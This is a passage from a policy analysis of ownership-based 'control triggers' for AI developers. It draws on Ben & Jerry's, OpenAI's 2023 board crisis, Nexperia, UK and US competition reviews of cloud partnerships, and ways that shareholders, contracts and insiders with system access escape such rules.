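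Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him everything he needed, including the Hebrew branding, to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The independent directors sued, saying this violated the merger agreement. They settled that December, so no court decided whether Unilever could bypass them this way. The settlement included $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds, but the directors fought Unilever in court again from 2024 over how it carried out the terms.

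In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. The new bylaws set a nine-year term limit that also applied to sitting directors, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the parent company's two appointees were left on the board, and Magnum planned to appoint a new independent chair. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

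Unilever couldn't dismiss the directors, but their power depended on staff who answered to Unilever and on bylaws that the new parent was prepared to rewrite. A control trigger that gave a guardian body new board seats could fail in the same way if the owner could later change who qualified for them.

### OpenAI: a decision that lasted five days

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had full legal control of the business, unlike those at Ben & Jerry's. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of this only minutes before the public did.

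The directors hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive on 19 November. Microsoft then announced that Altman and his colleagues would join it to run a new research group. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them unless the board resigned. They included Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive three days earlier, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. On 22 November the board announced Altman's return.

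Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit have since shown how little the directors had prepared for this reaction. In a deposition released in November 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Murati supplied much of the evidence. But the directors apparently had no agreement with Microsoft or the senior staff about what would happen next. According to Gioino, former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them.

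Sutskever also recalled that, during the crisis, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. If they had not reversed the dismissal, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, or two frontier developers might have become one. An irreversible dismissal could therefore have left control of AI more concentrated than before. Anyone who writes a rule that automatically removes a leader should plan for where the staff will go.

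The board reversed Altman's dismissal. When he rejoined the board in March 2024, three of the directors who had voted to remove him had left. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI within a year and started competing companies.

### Nexperia: when the factory does not follow the votes

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. The Chinese company Wingtech had owned it for about six years when, on 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. His order gave him the power, for up to a year, to block or reverse decisions to move Nexperia's assets, technology or staff, while normal production continued. The government feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving the company's capabilities out of Europe.

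Some of Nexperia's executives asked the Enterprise Chamber to intervene. It suspended Zhang on 1 October, and within a week it had given an outside director the deciding vote and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares under an administrator. The court was concerned, among other things, that Nexperia had ordered far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company that Zhang owned. A control trigger might transfer votes to an independent person in much the same way, although here a court had to order the transfer.

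On 4 October China stopped Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, and carmakers soon ran short of parts. Nexperia's Chinese unit told employees they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the parent stopped sending it wafers. China began allowing some exports in November, after talks between the American and Chinese presidents. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

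The minister's intervention lasted seven weeks, but the court's measures lasted longer. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into the company and left Zhang suspended. Wingtech did not get its votes back when the minister's intervention ended. The administrator held those votes but still could not make a factory in another country cooperate.

An automatic ownership rule was also part of the background. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a company on its restricted list, which included Wingtech. The Dutch minister denied acting for the Americans, but the court's ruling quoted Dutch records of a June meeting at which US officials said that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption. In November the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year as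 part of a trade truce, so this rule, like the one applied to TikTok, took effect automatically but did not stay in force.

### Whether guardians defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter warn, based on Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, that guardian bodies can do too much, because investors can't replace the guardians and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity. Critics usually expect these bodies to do too little, because investors, founders and staff wear them down. Guardians who do too much may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, the Israeli licensee now has permanent rights, and OpenAI kept Altman while losing the directors and several researchers who worried most about safety.

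Their preferred remedy is a "kill switch" like Anthropic's supermajority provision. They concede that this would also weaken the guardians' ability to protect the public and say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians are good for society. The paper discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission could clash sharply with profit, and two of them had a crisis. The risk looks smaller when measured per year. Ben & Jerry's had such guardians for about 25 years, OpenAI has had them for seven and Anthropic for three, which makes two crises in 35 years, or one every 17 or 18 years. With only two events, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every five years to one every 145,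 even assuming the risk was the same every year.

The definition also affects the result. Fried and Reiter exclude foundation-controlled companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because those foundations depend on the company's profits and so want much the same as investors. That is reasonable, but the count also leaves out the foundations at KPN and Mylan, which overrode shareholders for months and gave up their power after the bids had ended. Quiet successes are also hard to count. The Ben & Jerry's directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont, a dispute outsiders would hardly have noticed if the two sides hadn't later gone to court.

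It is also debatable whether the guardians achieved the opposite of their aims. Ben & Jerry's had been on sale in Israel since the late 1980s, so the directors failed to stop existing sales, although they did turn a renewable licence into a permanent right. At OpenAI, a law firm's review, which the company summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. The reconstituted board oversaw that review, so it isn't neutral evidence. But if it is right, the dismissal was not meant to protect safety, so a setback to safety would not be the opposite of its aim. Some of the researchers who left also continued to work on safety elsewhere.

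Defenders of guardian bodies can read the same events as evidence that the guardians had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that Ben & Jerry's structure exposed its mission to an unchecked parent company, and that the law should impose duties on such parents. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, which fits this reading. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left OpenAI, concluded in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under profit pressure, and that governments need to regulate them.

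A kill switch and stronger duties on owners are nearly opposite remedies, and two failures can't show which would have worked better. In both cases the guardians provoked a confrontation they lacked the means to win. Fried and Reiter also point out that competitors without guardians can take up the work that guardians refuse, as they can with a halt, and this point doesn't depend on the number of cases.

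### What an ownership threshold would have done

People know about all five episodes because somebody used a power and others fought back. When a foundation's option deters every bidder, there is no dispute to report. A drafter therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often a defence works or how often an automatic rule would fire by mistake. They can be used to test whether a rule based on ownership, such as a 25% trigger at each company, would have fired at the right time.

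| Company | Largest stake held by the relevant party | When a 25% trigger would have fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KPN | América Móvil, 29.8% | In 2012, more than a year before the bid |
| Mylan | Teva, 4.61% | Never |
| Ben & Jerry's | Unilever, 100% | At the purchase in 2000 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, 49% of the for-profit business | Before the crisis if economic stakes counted, never if only votes for the board counted |
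| Nexperia | Wingtech, 100% | At the purchase, about six years before the intervention |

The ownership trigger would have fired years too early or not at all, except perhaps at KPN. Even there, it would have cut América Móvil's votes while the company was a large investor with no announced plan to take over. A 30% threshold would not have been reached, because América Móvil stayed just below that level, at which Dutch law requires an offer for the whole company. An ownership trigger can control who acquires a large stake, but it can't detect when an existing owner starts to behave differently.

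Other triggers would have matched these events better. One based on a public takeover offer would have activated at both KPN and Mylan. One based on the departure of most of a guardian body within a year would have activated at OpenAI in November 2023 and at Ben & Jerry's around the start of 2026. At OpenAI, the outgoing directors had to negotiate their replacements with Altman's side while nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. A turnover trigger could have let an independent outsider choose the new directors and blocked changes to the governing documents for a year. Altman would probably still have returned, but he would have had less influence over who supervised him.

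## Contracts and competition files: control that share counts miss

By March 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had never appointed an OpenAI director. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, still concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. A trigger based on votes for the board would not have detected that influence.

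### The UK test of material influence

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that UK merger law recognises three levels of control. A company with material influence can affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. A company with de facto control can determine that policy, and one with a controlling interest has outright voting control. Officials look at votes and board seats, but also at supply contracts, loans and expertise.

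Microsoft's influence came mostly from contracts. It was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity instead. It also had an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA stopped short of finding de facto control because OpenAI had brought in new investors, arranged other computing power and made deals that did not suit Microsoft.

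Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name. The two companies were renegotiating their contracts around that time, so each account may have suited OpenAI's interests when it was given.

The finding also came too late to have any effect. The CMA normally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes known, and it had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. It could now ask only whether Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control, which took 15 months to answer. A control trigger should therefore respond to influence someone holds now, whenever they acquired it. But material influence has no sharp boundary, and officials had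 to read internal documents to assess it, so the test suits a yearly review better than an automatic rule.

### Notes, non-voting shares and side letters

Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic through non-voting shares and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A side letter, which is a separate agreement with one investor, also gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google and Anthropic signed the first version of the letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

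The CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, because other investors had similar consultation rights and Anthropic had split its purchases of computing power to avoid depending on one supplier. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) ended the inquiry into Amazon without deciding whether it had material influence, because the partnership did not meet the size thresholds. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25% in the UK.

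Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Amazon held $42.2 billion in Anthropic notes and $32 billion in preferred shares, none of which carried votes. Together they equaled about 19.5% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February. Anthropic's Class N shares give such partners no votes but leave their contracts in force.

Notes that convert into voting shares are a more direct way around a threshold. Suppose a developer has 100 million votes, and a fund holds 15 million of them plus a note that it can turn into 20 million new voting shares. The fund has 15% of the votes today and would have 29% (35 million of 120 million) after conversion. US disclosure rules count shares that a holder can acquire within 60 days, so they may not cover shares from a note that cannot be converted that soon. A trigger should count every such note as if its holder had already converted it.

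Contracts can also restrict a developer's decisions directly. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of the developer's important decisions. Another in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. The staff withheld many names and details to protect confidential information and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

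### A supplier who can leave

The partnerships required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. FTC staff thought such commitments, together with the work of moving to different chips and software, could make it hard for developers to leave. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

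Anthropic now buys computing capacity from several suppliers, one of which belongs to a competitor. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus includes a contract to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. InterCapital says either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk could therefore give Anthropic three months to replace capacity worth $15 billion a year. SpaceX would lose a very large customer, which makes a threat to do so less credible.

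Which supplier Anthropic depends on most is hard to tell. InterCapital puts Anthropic's disclosed commitments to Amazon, Google and SpaceX at about $145 billion. Amazon's $100 billion and SpaceX's maximum of $45 billion already add up to that sum, so it apparently includes no figure for Google. Amazon's contract is larger in total than SpaceX's, but it averages $10 billion a year over ten years, which is less per year than SpaceX's. capefearadvisors adds that the Amazon and Google deals appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. Outsiders therefore can't reliably measure Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers.

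### Insiders who command staff and systems

The CMA also examined internal documents about Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. After the dismissal, Microsoft had very little direct contact with the nonprofit's directors. It dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff, and gave its views on the new board through Altman. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events, because OpenAI's executives and employees had organised the petition for Altman's return.

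During those days, Altman's power would not have shown up in a share register or a list of directors, because it came from staff who were willing to follow him. Other insiders may have power through their access to systems. An engineer with enough permissions could start a training run or copy a model's weights without a vote.

Outsiders can have such access too. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one company called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge of its technology. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A trigger that halted OpenAI's training then might therefore have left Microsoft free to continue the same work. An effective halt would have to bind partners who have copies of the models, which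 requires a clause in their contracts.

### Government pressure and a federal stake

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can drive away customers among military contractors. Anthropic sued. anintent, citing Fortune, reported that the outcome could jeopardise billions in revenue. Anthropic had to bear that risk for months before a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The government had used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to change how it let people use its models.

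Other pressure worked faster, and officials used it to impose a partial halt without needing shares. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model at the administration's request. Around the same time, the administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models, and lifted the order after Anthropic said it had made immediate fixes.

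The US government may also become a shareholder. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving it 5% of the company, perhaps through a public investment fund. The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, but the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the whole board. The government's stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel also came without board seats (Thubron 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

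A stake of this size matters mainly because its owner is also the regulator. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* describes a June executive order on government review of models before their release. Officials could then be reviewing a model whose success would raise the value of the government's own shares, and a 25% trigger would not detect any of this.

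A trigger in a company's charter might detect a larger plan from Senator Bernie Sanders. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes his proposed one-time 50% tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, which would give the government votes and board seats. But Congress could exempt the government from any such trigger. Private documents therefore offer little protection against a legislature, and the main limits on officials have to come from courts and public law.

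### How holders avoid being counted

The carmaker Porsche used derivatives to conceal how close it was to controlling Volkswagen. On 26 October 2008 it disclosed that it held 42.6% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%. German law did not then require holders to reveal such options. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, which left less than 6% for everyone else. Traders who had bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares rushed to buy them back, and the price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000 within two trading days.

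Such options can lead to real control because the banks that sell them usually buy shares to cover their risk. Once the options end, the banks have no reason to keep the shares and will probably sell them to the option holder. Germany extended its disclosure rules to these contracts in 2012.

The hedge fund TCI used a similar method at the American railway CSX. It held swaps, another cash-settled derivative, on about 14% of the company, and spread them among eight banks so that none would have to disclose a stake above 5%. In June 2008 a federal judge in *CSX v. TCI* found that TCI had used the swaps to evade disclosure and had formed an undisclosed group with another fund, 3G. But he concluded that he had no power to stop the funds from voting, and their candidates won four board seats. In 2011 an appeals court could not agree on how to treat the swaps and sent the question of the group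 back to him. If the charter itself suspends the votes, a trigger does not depend on a court having the power to block them.

Chains of entities can also hide control. Suppose an investor owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 30% of a developer. Multiplying the percentages gives the investor only 7.8% of the developer, but the investor can direct the whole 30%. A rule that attributes all of an entity's votes to whoever controls it solves this problem, but it could count an investment firm as one holder even if its funds have separate managers who vote differently.

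To cover derivatives, a drafter can count the larger of a holder's votes and its total exposure to the share price. But if a fund has swaps on 10% of the shares and the bank on the other side covers its risk by buying 10%, the rule counts the same shares twice. Exempting banks that promise not to vote such shares would mostly fix this.

Loose groups of shareholders are the hardest to define. Suppose three pension funds with 9% each sign a letter asking a developer to allow independent safety tests. A broad rule could count them as one holder with 27% and take away their votes above 25%. The funds might keep quiet to avoid this, which would strengthen the managers they wanted to question. A Delaware court struck down the Williams poison pill because of the same problem.

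False alarms would be common because most contact between shareholders is innocent. If two of 200 such contacts in a year were real attempts to gain control, a broad rule that caught both and 10% of the innocent ones would flag about 22 contacts, of which only 9% would be real. A narrow rule that requires proof of an agreement might catch one of the two and 1% of the innocent contacts, so one in three of its alarms would be real. The broad rule is acceptable if flagged shareholders only have to explain the contact, but they should lose their votes only under the narrow rule.

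### Other things a trigger could measure

| Measure | Whether an auditor can check it | Who would detect a crossing | How someone could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board seats and rights to fill them | Yes, from the charter, contracts and minutes | Company secretary or guardian body | Choose friendly directors who look independent |
| Share of computing power from one supplier | Yes, with access to invoices and contracts | Finance staff or outside auditor | Sign back-up contracts that nobody could use |
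| Who can authorise a large training run | Partly, from permissions and records of chip use | Security staff or data-centre operator | Split one run into many small ones |
| Who can copy model weights | Partly, from permissions and tests | Security staff or outside tester | Share accounts, alter logs or use a partner's copy |

Board seats are the easiest to audit, but the trigger should also count unused rights. Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit under its 2019 and 2021 agreements. The rule also needs to cover personal ties, since FTC staff noted that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. A guardian body that properly appoints most of the board would need an exemption, or it would set off the trigger as soon as the rule took effect.

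For suppliers, the notice period matters as much as the percentage. Let s be the share of computing power that one supplier provides, and r the share that the developer could replace before the supplier's notice runs out. If the supplier left, the developer would lose

s − r

of its computing power for a time, or nothing if r is at least as large as s. With s at 30% and r at 10%, it would lose a fifth of its capacity. An auditor can verify s from invoices, but r is an estimate that managers could inflate. Moving votes would not supply any chips either. A more useful consequence would be a duty to negotiate longer notice or reserve other capacity, with the guardian body's consent required for any new exclusive contract.

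A rule on training runs could require two people from separate parts of the company to approve any run that uses more than 5% of the developer's chips. The trigger would activate if one person could approve such a run alone. Someone could avoid the 5% threshold by starting 20 runs at 4% each, so the rule should apply to the total computing power each person authorises in a month. The first approver also must not be able to dismiss the second, which is difficult to arrange when the first is the chief executive.

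Access to weights is the measure closest to the exclusive access that Forethought warned about. In 2023 Anthropic recommended that developers require two people to authorise sensitive actions on systems that train and host frontier models. An outside tester could check such a rule by trying to copy a harmless file that is protected in the same way as the weights. The developer would have to send logs to someone outside the company as they are written, or an administrator could erase the evidence. The test would still miss copies in a partner's data centre unless the partner agreed to the same checks.

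Of the four measures, only rights over the board are clear enough to move votes automatically. Supplier dependence and system access change for ordinary reasons, such as a new contract or an engineer covering for a colleague, so many harmless changes would trigger an automatic halt. Crossing a threshold on those measures could instead immediately alert the guardian body and freeze the disputed permission for a few days. Someone would then have to decide what to do, under the same pressure from investors and staff that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.
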